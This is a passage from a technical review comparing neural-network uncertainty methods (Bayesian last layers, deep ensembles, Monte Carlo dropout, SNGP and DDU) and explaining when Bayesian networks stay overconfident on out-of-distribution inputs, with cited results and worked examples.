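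The benefit was largest in an exploration task where one action gives a high reward only in a small region. In the hardest version, the reward lost relative to a random policy was 21.8 for the new method and 55.8 for the plain last layer. However, the variational last layer of Harrison and colleagues, which also has no distribution over earlier weights, scored 24.4 on this task and 95% on the wines. Training and fitting the last layer differently therefore achieved most of the same improvement.

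### The two sides ran different tests

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues compared two last-layer models, one with a wider prior than the other. Their main comparisons omit full linearisation, which their method is meant to approximate, although it appears in an illustration with a single input. Wilson and colleagues included full linearisation and found no consistent advantage over using only the last layer. The two results are compatible if the plain last-layer model in the first study mainly needed a wider prior. In the second study, the sampling method has an adjustable starting scale that plays the role of the prior variance.

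The measures also differ. Wilson and colleagues used AUROC in their image and GPT-2 tests, and AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ranked by uncertainty. If full linearisation tripled the variance on every input, these tests would show no difference, even if the last layer's variance was three times too small. Their NLL results on UCI data do depend on the size of the variance, and the last layer also performed well there.

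The disagreement with Watson and colleagues has more to do with how the networks were trained and what they were tested on. Wilson and colleagues trained their networks in the ordinary way and added the distribution afterwards, so the features could not adapt to it. They also tested mostly on familiar data and on images from other datasets, whereas the worst failures in the 2021 study came from robot movements outside the range of the training data. A Bayesian last layer could do well on Wilson and colleagues' tests and still be badly overconfident on movements like these.

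## How do deep ensembles and dropout compare on out-of-distribution inputs?

Deep ensembles have usually done better than Monte Carlo dropout on corrupted images and on images from classes absent from the training data. In genomics and materials science, dropout has sometimes done better. Both methods can make confident but wrong predictions on inputs far outside the training range.

### Random starts and random masks

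A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data. Each network starts from different random weights and usually sees the examples in a different order. For a new input, the ensemble averages the class probabilities its members predict and uses the spread between those predictions as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. At each training step, dropout randomly switches off units in the chosen layers, each with a fixed probability such as 10%. Dropout is normally turned off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, so each pass through the network switches off a different random set of units and gives a slightly different prediction. One then averages these predictions as if they came from separate networks.

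Suppose we train the one-unit network from the previous section, $w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x + b)$, on examples that all have $x = 1$ and the label 1. The network fits the data exactly whenever $w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 + b) = 1$. Three training runs might end at $w = 1, b = 0$, at $w = 0.5, b = 1$ and at $w = 0.25, b = 3$. In an ensemble of these three networks, every member predicts 1 at $x = 1$, but at $x = 10$ they predict 10, 5.5 and 3.25.

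Now apply dropout to the first of these solutions. Split its unit into ten identical ones that each contribute a tenth of the prediction, and drop each with probability $p = 0.1$. The units that stay on count for $1/(1-p)$ as much, which keeps the average prediction the same. If unit $i$ contributes $c_i$, the variance across masks is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i^2.$$

The standard deviation is therefore 0.105 at $x = 1$ and 1.05 at $x = 10$, or about 10.5% of the prediction at both points. Dropout makes this network uncertain even about its training data. It also almost never produces the other solutions, since fewer than one mask in 500 gives a prediction below 6 at $x = 10$.

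The formula for dropout's variance does not include the number of training examples, so more training data reduces the variance only if it changes the trained weights. In a deep ensemble, the spread is zero if every run reaches the same solution, even when there is little training data.

### Training, prediction and memory

ResNet-50, for example, has 25.6 million weights and 2,048 last-layer features, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The last-layer Laplace approximation in this example uses a Kronecker-factored covariance.

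| Method | Training runs | Numbers to store | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, 5 members | 5 | 128 million | 5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 30 passes | 1 | 25.6 million | 30 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1, plus one pass over the training data | 30.8 million | 1, then sampled logits |

Ensembles take more computation than dropout to train but less to make predictions. If training takes 90 passes over the 1.28 million images, and each training step needs about three times the computation of a prediction, the ensemble's four extra training runs equal about 1.4 billion predictions by a single network. Dropout needs 25 more forward passes per input than the ensemble, so the ensemble has used less computation in total after about 55 million inputs.

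Ensemble members can train and run in parallel, and a processor can handle many dropout passes as one batch, so both methods may take much less time than these counts suggest. Dropout also needs less compute if it acts only in the late layers, because all passes can then share the output of the earlier layers. If it acts only on the final features, prediction takes one full pass and 30 evaluations of the last layer, but every evaluation uses the same feature map, as in last-layer Laplace.

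Dropout may not suit an existing network. The standard ResNet-50, for example, has no dropout layers and would normally have to be retrained with them, whereas last-layer Laplace works on the network as it is.

### How ensembles became the standard comparison

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) showed that, under certain assumptions, training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process. Many networks already used dropout, so people could get uncertainty estimates from them without retraining.

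A year later, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles as a simpler alternative in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2017). They trained every member on all the data and relied on random initialization to make the members differ. On images from classes not seen in training, their ensembles were less confident than dropout.

The 2019 tests by Ovadia and colleagues made ensembles the usual standard of comparison. As image corruption increased, every method became less accurate and less well calibrated, but ensembles generally performed best. Five members were enough for most of the benefit. A method's calibration on clean images did not reliably predict its calibration on corrupted ones.

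More recent image studies have mostly found an advantage for ensembles too. In 2025, Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembling was still one of the most effective ways to improve calibration under natural shifts, and that recalibrating each member before averaging worked better than recalibrating the average. Ensembles also did better overall in the 2026 image tests by Wilson and colleagues, described earlier.

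### Variations on one trained network

*On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification* (Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues, 2020) tested four ways of turning one trained network into many, applying each to the last layer alone and to the whole network. One was dropout. Two others continued training and saved the weights at intervals, either with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or with added Gaussian noise (Langevin dynamics). The fourth was the bootstrap, which retrains on random resamples of the data.

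For the OOD tests, the networks were trained on half the classes of a dataset, and the other half served as unfamiliar inputs. The table gives the AUROC for the last layer, then for the whole network. Each figure is the best among the two or three uncertainty scores reported.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6% | 78.9% | 71.5% |
| Dropout | 91.6%, 94.0% | 79.3%, 79.5% | 72.2%, 73.6% |
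| Bootstrap | 88.5%, 90.9% | 79.0%, 79.4% | 71.7%, 72.0% |
| SGD | 89.5%, 93.6% | 79.2%, 79.1% | 72.6%, 71.9% |
| Langevin dynamics | 91.8%, 94.1% | 79.4%, 79.0% | 72.8%, 71.3% |

Brosse and colleagues conclude that the last-layer versions perform about as well as the full ones, which is true on CIFAR-10, where all nine results lie within 0.6 percentage points. But on MNIST, every method did better when applied to the whole network, by 2.3 to 4.1 points. On CIFAR-100, dropout and the bootstrap did better on the whole network, and the other two methods did better on the last layer. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

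Results on familiar images were also mixed. On CIFAR-100, every last-layer version was better than its full counterpart at ranking correct predictions above errors. But with SGD, the full version was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.096 compared with 0.18 for the last-layer version.

The study is sometimes relevant to whether a last-layer method can replace a deep ensemble, but it does not answer that question, because every version, including those that changed the whole network, started from the same trained weights. Brosse and colleagues left a comparison with independently trained networks for future work.

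### Why heads on one feature map agree

A last-layer ensemble places several linear output layers, called heads, on one feature map. It needs only one pass through the main network, but the heads tend to give nearly identical predictions. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the missing disagreement between the heads can be restored.

They attribute the agreement to the training signal that the heads share through the feature map. But the feature map was frozen in their main experiments, so it received no training signal. A simpler explanation is that, with fixed features, the usual classification loss is convex in a head's weights. It has no separate local minima where heads with different initial weights could end up, so training moves all the heads towards the same predictions.

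One remedy is to penalise heads whose weights point in similar directions. This made the weights almost perpendicular but had much less effect on the predictions. If two features were equal on every training image, for example, heads with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) would give the same output on all those images, even though their weights are perpendicular. They would disagree only on an input where the two features differ.

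Gillis, Spadon and colleagues therefore penalised similar activations instead. They gave each head $k$ a small hidden layer with $D$ outputs, collected the centred outputs of all $K$ heads on $N$ training images in a matrix $Z$, and added a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{KD}\left\lVert \frac{1}{N} Z^\top Z - I \right\rVert_F^2$$

to the loss. This penalty is zero when all the outputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

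An experiment compared ten heads with ten separate networks, using a small network trained on five CIFAR-10 classes. The unfamiliar images came from the other five classes and from SVHN. AUROC is based on mutual information for the ensembles and on confidence for the single network.

| Method | Variance between members on familiar images (× 1,000) | AUROC, other CIFAR-10 classes | AUROC, SVHN | Calibration error |
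|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 62.3% | 72.3% | 0.119 |
| Heads with perpendicular weights | 0.05 | 64.4% | 67.9% | 0.135 |
| Heads with uncorrelated activations | 9.3 | 59.1% | 60.5% | 0.090 |
| Deep ensemble | 22.1 | 66.6% | 67.2% | 0.035 |

The activation penalty restored about 42% of the deep ensemble's variance and closed about 45% of the gap in calibration error, but it gave the lowest AUROC on both kinds of unfamiliar image. More disagreement helps detect unfamiliar images only if the increase is larger on them than on familiar ones.

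The penalty worked better on the features of a stronger network, a ResNet-18 with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With 32 heads, it raised the average AUROC from 84.3% to 85.8% on datasets similar to CIFAR-10, such as CIFAR-100, and from 89.2% to 91.2% on less similar ones, such as SVHN. The calibration error fell from 0.044 to 0.008. But the single network's ordinary confidence already reached 85.9% and 90.9%, so the heads added almost nothing to detection. A score based on the distance to the nearest training images in feature space did better than both, with 88.7% and 93.4%. This comparison did not include a deep ensemble.

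### Far outside the training range

Averaging several ReLU networks does not guarantee lower confidence far from the training data, because each network's confidence is close to 100% there. With two classes and five networks, the ensemble's confidence approaches 100% if all five predict the same class, 80% if four do, and 60% if three do.

When Grefsrud and colleagues trained ensembles on two-variable data, the members of each ensemble usually agreed. Far from the data, the ensembles and dropout both gave probabilities close to 100%, while a Gaussian process stayed near 50% with high uncertainty. In one case the ensemble members disagreed, and the ensemble's uncertainty was high but erratic. With tanh units instead of ReLUs, ensembles became more uncertain away from the data, but not consistently.

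Some of that confidence was justified, because in these artificial data one class becomes far more common than the other at large distances. On one of the two datasets, the networks matched the true frequencies in the tail almost perfectly. Grefsrud and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, in which both classes had the same distribution, so the right answer was 50% everywhere. Far from the data, the predictions of ensembles and dropout varied widely with direction and with the network's settings. The Gaussian process stayed near 50%, but its uncertainty shrank to almost zero everywhere as the training set grew.

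The same problem occurs in regression. An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained such models on 90% of 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms. They compared random starts, dropout, the bootstrap and snapshots, which are copies of one network saved every 100 epochs late in training. Each method produced 100 models.

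On familiar arrangements, the bootstrap's uncertainty correlated most strongly with the actual error, followed by dropout's. However, the bootstrap was often overconfident, while dropout's average uncertainty matched or exceeded its average error. Random starts and snapshots performed almost identically, although snapshots need only one training run.

Kurniawan and colleagues then stretched and compressed the simulated crystals. As a crystal left the training range, the uncertainty of all four methods rose more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. For diamond, most reference energies lay more than one standard deviation from the prediction.

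Raising the dropout rate above 10% widened the uncertainty, but at 80% the network could no longer learn the energy curve. The networks used tanh units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, which might explain why the ensemble members' predictions stopped differing. But the units had also levelled off near the crystal's normal size, so Kurniawan and colleagues do not consider this a full explanation. A graph neural network with a different design was overconfident too. A low uncertainty from any of these methods could therefore mean that the arrangement of atoms is similar to the training data or extremely different from it.

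### Where dropout did better, and where it failed

Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, compared ensembles of ten networks against dropout and mean-field variational inference over all layers, each with 100 passes. They trained the models to predict which of three proteins bind to a human RNA sequence, then applied them to eight coronavirus genomes.

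In Saran and colleagues' tests, the AUROC for distinguishing viral from human sequences was 89% for dropout, 87% for mean-field inference and 84% for ensembles. At a threshold that only 5% of human sequences exceeded, dropout flagged 41% of the viral sequences, mean-field inference 35% and ensembles 26%, so every method missed most of them. Dropout's result depended on its settings, and its uncertainty on RNA and DNA sequences was close to zero when only one layer had dropout at prediction time.

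Dropout did much worse when the task was to recognise types of bone marrow cell from their gene activity. It was uncertain about every cell, even though it classified 98% to 99% of them correctly. This may be because the network had only ten units per layer and dropped 30% of them, so each mask removed a large part of the network.

Saran and colleagues then reduced the training examples of one cell type from 2,673 to 587. This tests a rare class rather than an unknown one, but epistemic uncertainty should still rise. For cells that the model assigned to that type, the typical standard deviation rose about 50-fold with mean-field inference and a little more than twofold with ensembles, but did not change with dropout. However, mean-field inference took longer to train, and in some runs on the RNA data it was less accurate than the other methods.

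The size of the training set and the use of pretrained weights can also make a large difference. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compared mean-field inference with ordinary networks, but not with ensembles or dropout. With 1,000 MNIST training images, using predictive entropy to detect images from four other collections gave an average AUROC of 73.3% for the ordinary network and 91.8% for the Bayesian one. The Bayesian network was also more accurate on digits (95.2% versus 88.3%), which could account for part of the gain. With 5,000 images, the accuracies were within a percentage point of each other, but the AUROCs were still 79.4% and 95.6%.

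On CIFAR-10, also with 5,000 training images, both networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and the AUROC rose only from 90.5% to 91.2%. A large advantage in a network trained from scratch may therefore almost disappear in a pretrained one. Mutual information did much worse than entropy, with an AUROC of 68.7%. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the choice of prior.

### Could one larger network do the same?

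An ensemble of five networks has five times as many weights as one of its members, so it might be fairer to compare it with a larger single network. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that a larger image classifier could match an ensemble's accuracy, its detection of OOD images and its robustness to shifts. Performance on unfamiliar images depended mainly on performance on familiar ones, and disagreement between ensemble members contributed little to detection.

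Ensembles still have advantages over a single larger network. Someone who already has a good architecture can train it five times without designing or tuning a larger one. A single network also gives only one probability vector, so it can't separate disagreement between models from ambiguity in the input. A regression network with a fixed noise level, however large, gives the same uncertainty for every input. This is one reason the ordinary network did so much worse than the ensemble in the earlier robot task with new arm positions. A larger network might have made smaller errors there, but it still couldn't have increased its uncertainty where it was wrong.

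The 2026 results of Gillis, Spadon and colleagues partly support the objection. Their single network detected house numbers better than the deep ensemble did, and adding disagreement between heads made detection worse. But the ensemble had less than a third of the single network's calibration error. They did not test a larger single network, so they cannot say whether one would have closed that gap.

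### Disagreement can shrink as networks grow

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggested that a large network may behave like an average of many smaller ones, which would reduce the disagreement between ensemble members. If each member averages $m$ independent subnetworks whose predictions have variance $v$, the variance between members is only $v/m$, so with ten subnetworks per member it is a tenth of the variance between subnetworks.

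Kirsch demonstrated this decline with explicit ensembles of ensembles and found a similar one as single networks became wider, in both simple networks and large image models. Implicit averaging may explain the decline in wider networks, but this has not been established, because those networks might agree for other reasons.

Losing disagreement between members affects mutual information more than the average prediction. The earlier pair of models, which predict 90/10 and 10/90, have a mutual information of 0.368 nats. If every ensemble member contains both as subnetworks, each member predicts 50/50. The average is still 50/50, but the mutual information is zero, so all of the uncertainty appears aleatoric. Ranking inputs by the entropy of the average gives the same result as before, but mutual information no longer helps choose which examples to label.

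Kirsch recovered some of the disagreement by splitting a large network into diverse subnetworks. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues cite this work when they discuss why their network heads agree, but those heads share one fixed feature map, which is a different cause from network size. Their experiments therefore don't test whether ensembles of larger networks disagree less.

### Choosing by kind of input

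Deep ensembles have the strongest evidence in their favor on corrupted images and natural shifts that don't change the labels, and their main benefit is better calibration. If five networks require too much computation, snapshots from a single training run may be worth trying, though their good results on carbon came from data similar to the training data.

On inputs from unknown classes, the methods often differ by only a few percentage points in AUROC, and their ranking varies between fields. It makes sense to start with the confidence of a single network and add ensemble members or dropout masks only if they improve on it in the intended application.

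Foong and colleagues proved that a shallow dropout network's variance can't peak in the gaps between clusters of training data. Deeper dropout networks can do well on such gaps. In tests by Watson and colleagues, dropout did better than ensembles on the gaps in the carbon dioxide record, but ensembles did better on both robot tasks.

Neither deep ensembles nor dropout guarantees that confidence falls as inputs move arbitrarily far from the data. A Gaussian over the last layer's weights at least keeps a two-class network's confidence below 100%, and the infinite-feature extension lowers it to chance, but only at distances that ordinary images never reach.

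## When does a Bayesian network stay confident on an unfamiliar input?

A network that is Bayesian only in its last layer stays confident when its feature map gives an unfamiliar input much the same features as familiar inputs. A network with a distribution over every weight can also stay confident, even with exact inference, if its prior lets the training data determine its predictions where there are no data. Averaging over many networks can also make the predictions worse. In one test on corrupted images, a fully Bayesian network was 25 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary one.

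### Two inputs with the same features

Suppose a network has two input variables and a single feature, $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$, and $x_2$ is zero in every training example, like a corner pixel that is always black. The weight $w_2$ has no effect on the fit, so weight decay shrinks it to zero. If $w_1$ is 1, the familiar input (1, 0) and the unfamiliar input (1, 5) both have a feature value of 1. The last layer receives only this number, so it gives both inputs the same prediction with the same uncertainty, whatever the distribution over its weights.

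Familiar and unfamiliar inputs can also have overlapping features when every input variable varies during training, because training doesn't reward features that are useless for the task. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and tested it on dogs. Separating cats from trucks doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs. Their detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread. Its AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance.

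Li and colleagues also examined four larger tests of this kind, with networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones. Even with examples of the unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have, the classifier could not cleanly separate the harder datasets from the familiar images. They call the remaining error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might have reduced it.

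Much of the rest of the error came from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that were best for detecting a particular unfamiliar dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one dataset made detection worse on others, so one can't choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

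### How much of the error comes from overlap?

In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) tried to measure how much of the error in OOD detection comes from overlap and how much comes from the extrapolation that makes ReLU networks overconfident far from the data. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs.

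Pearce and colleagues compared two scores for detecting unfamiliar images. The first, the entropy of the softmax probabilities, is high only near a decision boundary, so it misses unfamiliar images whose features lie far from the boundary. The second uses the density of a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training features, and is high wherever those features are rare. They attributed the density score's better results partly to extrapolation, where entropy misses unfamiliar images far from the boundary, and partly to ambiguous familiar images, which also have high entropy. They attributed all the remaining error to overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar images.

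| Training data | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 0.5 points |
| FashionMNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 1.5 points |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 93.2% | 6.8 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 10.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 17.5 points |
| Average | 88.4% | 92.6% | 7.4 points |

The paper prints 0.7 for CIFAR-10 in the last column, but the AUROC and average it reports imply 10.7. On average, extrapolation accounts for 4.2 points and overlap accounts for 7.4, but extrapolation accounts for more than overlap on the two simplest datasets.

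The figure for overlap is probably too high, because it includes any error from a poor density estimate. Pearce and colleagues put considerable effort into tuning the mixture, but a ResNet-18 has 512 features, and density is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. Li and colleagues' 2025 results suggest that this difficulty matters, since dropping irrelevant directions improved their distance score so much. Some of the 7.4 points may therefore come from unfamiliar images whose features are different but which the density estimate failed to separate.

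When Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, the density score reached an average AUROC of 100.0%, so almost no overlap remained between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Pretraining gives a network features that it would not have learned from the final task alone. But this experiment also used different datasets, including satellite images, pets and flowers, which may be easier to tell apart than CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

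Pearce and colleagues also explain why plain softmax confidence works as well as it does for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Unfamiliar images rarely contain the patterns that a network's later layers respond to, so their features tend to be smaller or to occur in unusual combinations. Smaller features give smaller logits and lower confidence.

A Bayesian last layer can give an unfamiliar image a low logit variance if the image's features are small, because the variance grows with the square of the features. If the features are those of a training image scaled down to 30%, the logit variance is only 9% as large. Confidence still falls because the logits shrink, but a detector that used only the logit variance would rank the unfamiliar image as more familiar than the training image.

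### Feature maps that preserve distances

One way to address overlap is to constrain the feature map so that inputs far apart stay far apart. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which does this by constraining the earlier layers, and also replaces the last layer.

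The constraint, spectral normalisation, limits how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector. It is used in residual networks, where each block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. If $g$ multiplies distances by at most $c < 1$, the block multiplies the distance between two inputs by a number between $1-c$ and $1+c$, so distinct inputs can't have identical outputs.

The guarantee weakens with depth. With $c = 0.5$, one block can halve a distance, and ten blocks can reduce it to about a thousandth. Layers that output fewer values than they receive also discard information, whatever the size of their weights. Even if the network preserves pixel distances perfectly, they may poorly reflect differences in meaning, since shifting a photograph slightly can change many pixels.

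The last layer of SNGP approximates a Gaussian process with random features. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) gives the variance of its logits as

$$\phi(x)^\top (\Psi^\top\Psi + I)^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \phi(x) = \cos\bigl(W f(x) + b\bigr),$$

where $f(x)$ is the output of the earlier layers, $W$ and $b$ are random and stay fixed, and $\Psi$ contains the values of $\phi$ for the training examples. This is the regression formula for a Bayesian last layer with noise and prior variances of 1, so SNGP is itself a partially Bayesian network. What differs is the features. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the variance can't grow without limit as it does with ReLU features.

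*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer account of SNGP, describes the variance as proportional to the distance from the training points in feature space. More precisely, the variance rises with distance and then levels off near its prior value.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) also uses spectral normalisation, but has no distribution over weights. Its method, DDU, fits one Gaussian per class to the features after training and treats low density as high epistemic uncertainty. It uses the softmax probabilities to measure aleatoric uncertainty, but only where the density is high. DDU and SNGP both assign the same uncertainty to inputs with the same features, so only the constraint on the earlier layers can help keep the features of unfamiliar inputs separate from those of familiar ones.

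### Later tests of these methods

The original papers reported that both methods roughly matched deep ensembles. The SNGP paper tested its method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of requests to a virtual assistant, some of them outside the assistant's scope. In 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg still described SNGP as one of the strongest single-network methods.

*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) reports less favourable results from testing seven methods on brain signals recorded while people imagined movements. DDU and DUQ, another single-network method, came last, so constraining the features did not help on this kind of data. DDU scored 0.141 below Monte Carlo dropout, 0.089 below deep ensembles and 0.066 below plain softmax confidence. The paper calls softmax the best method, but dropout ranks higher in its pairwise comparisons.

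Paplhám and colleagues compared SNGP and DDU with last-layer Laplace on ten image datasets, evaluating epistemic uncertainty with a measure other than OOD detection. Neither was consistently better or worse than last-layer Laplace, which places no constraint on the feature map.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tested a penalty called CenterLoss, which does the opposite of preserving distances by pulling the features of each training image towards the average for its class. On CIFAR-10, the penalty improved accuracy but reduced the average AUROC of a detector based on Mahalanobis distance from 94.8% to 93.7%. The drop is small, but we would expect it if tighter clusters discard information that distinguishes unfamiliar images. Ray's detector also beat a deep ensemble, which had an AUROC of 88.3%, but the comparison is unfair to the ensemble because part of the detector was trained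 on house-number images and one of the three test sets consisted of other house-number images.

Using several feature maps, as a deep ensemble does, is another way to reduce the effect of overlap. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, found that deep ensembles clearly did better than a single ResNet-50 at separating ImageNet photographs from textures and pictures of wildlife, although the single network was highly competitive at identifying its own errors on ImageNet. This fits the explanation that different feature maps help, but Hofman and colleagues did not test why the ensembles did better.

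### Exact inference does not guarantee uncertainty

Overlap would matter less if the weights in the earlier layers also had a distribution, since different settings of those weights could give an unfamiliar input different features. But D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that even a fully Bayesian network with exact inference would not necessarily be uncertain away from its data.

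Their simplest counterexample has only two hypotheses, $g$ and $h$, which give different answers at every input. Suppose $g(x) = x$, $h(x) = x + 1$, $g$ is true, and the noise variance is 1. After 20 examples, the odds in favour of $g$ are typically about 22,000 to 1. The model is then almost certain of its prediction at $x = 1{,}000{,}000$, even if all the examples had $x$ between 0 and 1. This is correct inference under a prior that allows only two functions, because data that nearly rules out $h$ on one range of inputs nearly rules it out everywhere.

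A neural network can represent far more than two functions, but its prior still makes some of them much more probable than others. To study that prior without errors from approximate inference, D'Angelo and Henning used infinitely wide networks. With suitably scaled random weights, such a network is a Gaussian process, and regression with it has an exact solution. A Gaussian process is defined by its kernel $k(x, x')$, the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. After training on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the variance at a new input $x$ is

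$$k(x, x) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i(x)\, k(x, x_i),$$

where the coefficients $\beta_i$ depend on the inputs and the noise, but not on the labels.

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2 / 2\ell^2)$, depends only on the distance between the inputs, so the first term is the same everywhere and the sum is large only near training points. Uncertainty starts out equal at every input and falls where there are data, so it tends to be higher where the training data are sparser.

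In the kernel of a wide ReLU network, both terms depend on how far the inputs are from the origin. With one hidden layer, one input variable, and weight and bias variances of 1, the variance before training is $1.5 + x^2/2$, which is 1.5 at $x = 0$ and 73.5 at $x = 12$. The table shows the variance after training on a single example at $x = 10$, with noise variance 1 and $\ell = 2$ for the RBF kernel.

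| Input | Distance from the example | RBF kernel | ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.82 | 1.46 |
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.34 |

With the RBF kernel, the variance rises with distance from the example. With the ReLU kernel, the variance is lower at 0 than at 12, although 0 is five times as far from the example. The variance at 0 was already low before the example was added, and the example reduced it only slightly.

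D'Angelo and Henning found the same kind of mismatch with two input variables. When the training data formed two concentric rings, the RBF kernel gave high uncertainty in the empty centre and between the rings, but ReLU networks did not. They also used HMC to sample the weights of finite-width networks. The uncertainty plots resembled those for infinite width even when the layers were only moderately wide, so the behaviour is not limited to infinite networks.

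Uncertainty depended on both the architecture and the prior over the weights. Networks with cosine units, whose kernel is close to the RBF kernel, were appropriately uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. In one example, two priors for the same network both fitted the data well but gave very different uncertainty away from the data.

### When better predictions mean less uncertainty

A prior that improves predictions can also remove a model's uncertainty on inputs away from the training data. D'Angelo and Henning trained two Gaussian processes on 35 noisy points from a sine curve, with inputs between 0 and 12.5. One used the RBF kernel, and the other used a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic kernel had a mean squared test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel, though the margins of error overlap. It also had a higher marginal likelihood.

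Outside the range of the training data, the model with the RBF kernel became uncertain, while the model with the periodic kernel confidently repeated the curve. This confidence is justified if the true function is periodic, but it means the model's uncertainty can't be used to detect that an input of 100 is unfamiliar. If the true function stops being periodic at 13, the model makes confident errors beyond that point.

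Uncertainty might be used to warn that an input differs from the training data or to estimate how wrong the prediction could be. The two agree under the RBF kernel because its prior assumes that data provide almost no information about the function at distant inputs. They differ whenever the prior contains knowledge about how the function continues beyond the data.

### Do the small examples carry over to images?

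The two-hypothesis example holds in any number of dimensions, because it concerns Bayesian inference itself. The kernel comparison is much less general. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) acknowledge in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, a shorter version of the same work, that their experiments cover only problems with few input variables.

For an image test in the longer paper, D'Angelo and Henning split the MNIST digits into five pairs, trained on 1,000 images from one pair at a time, and treated the labels as numbers so that inference stayed exact. The unfamiliar images showed either the other eight digits or clothing from FashionMNIST.

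| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, $\ell = 1$ | 99.4% | 84.9% | 89.3% |
| RBF, $\ell = 5$ | 99.5% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| RBF, $\ell = 10$ | 99.4% | 88.4% | 99.0% |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 88.4% | 99.5% |

The RBF kernel no longer had an advantage. On clothing, the ReLU kernel had the highest AUROC of the four, and on other digits the kernels differed by less than the variation between tasks.

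D'Angelo and Henning attribute this to how the RBF kernel measures distance. Some pictures of clothing are closer to the training digits, pixel by pixel, than some test digits are. With a short length scale, test digits can therefore fall outside the region of low uncertainty, while with a long one, pictures of clothing can fall inside it.

These results weaken the case that ReLU networks are especially unsuitable for detecting unfamiliar images, but they don't restore the guarantee. Even with exact inference and a high average AUROC, the ReLU kernel gave one digit much higher uncertainty than one picture of clothing.

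### When averaging makes predictions worse

In the network with the unused input $x_2$, ordinary training set $w_2$ to zero. Bayesian inference over all the weights instead leaves the posterior of $w_2$ the same as its prior, because the training data contain no information about $w_2$. If the prior is Gaussian with variance 1, and $w_1$ and the output weight are held at 1 for simplicity, the prediction for the input (1, 5) is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 + 5w_2)$. This varies widely across posterior draws of $w_2$. It is zero in 42% of draws, and its standard deviation is 3.3.

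The network is now more uncertain on the unfamiliar input, which a distribution over the last layer could not achieve. But the average prediction has moved from 1 to 2.5, because the ReLU sets negative sums to zero and keeps positive ones. If $x_2$ is only noise, the ordinary network's prediction of 1 was right and averaging has made the prediction worse.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) showed that this happens in real networks. Covariate shift means that the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and labels does not, for example when noise corrupts a photograph of a dog. A ResNet-20 sampled with HMC was more than five percentage points more accurate than the MAP network on clean CIFAR-10 images. But on the most heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP network.

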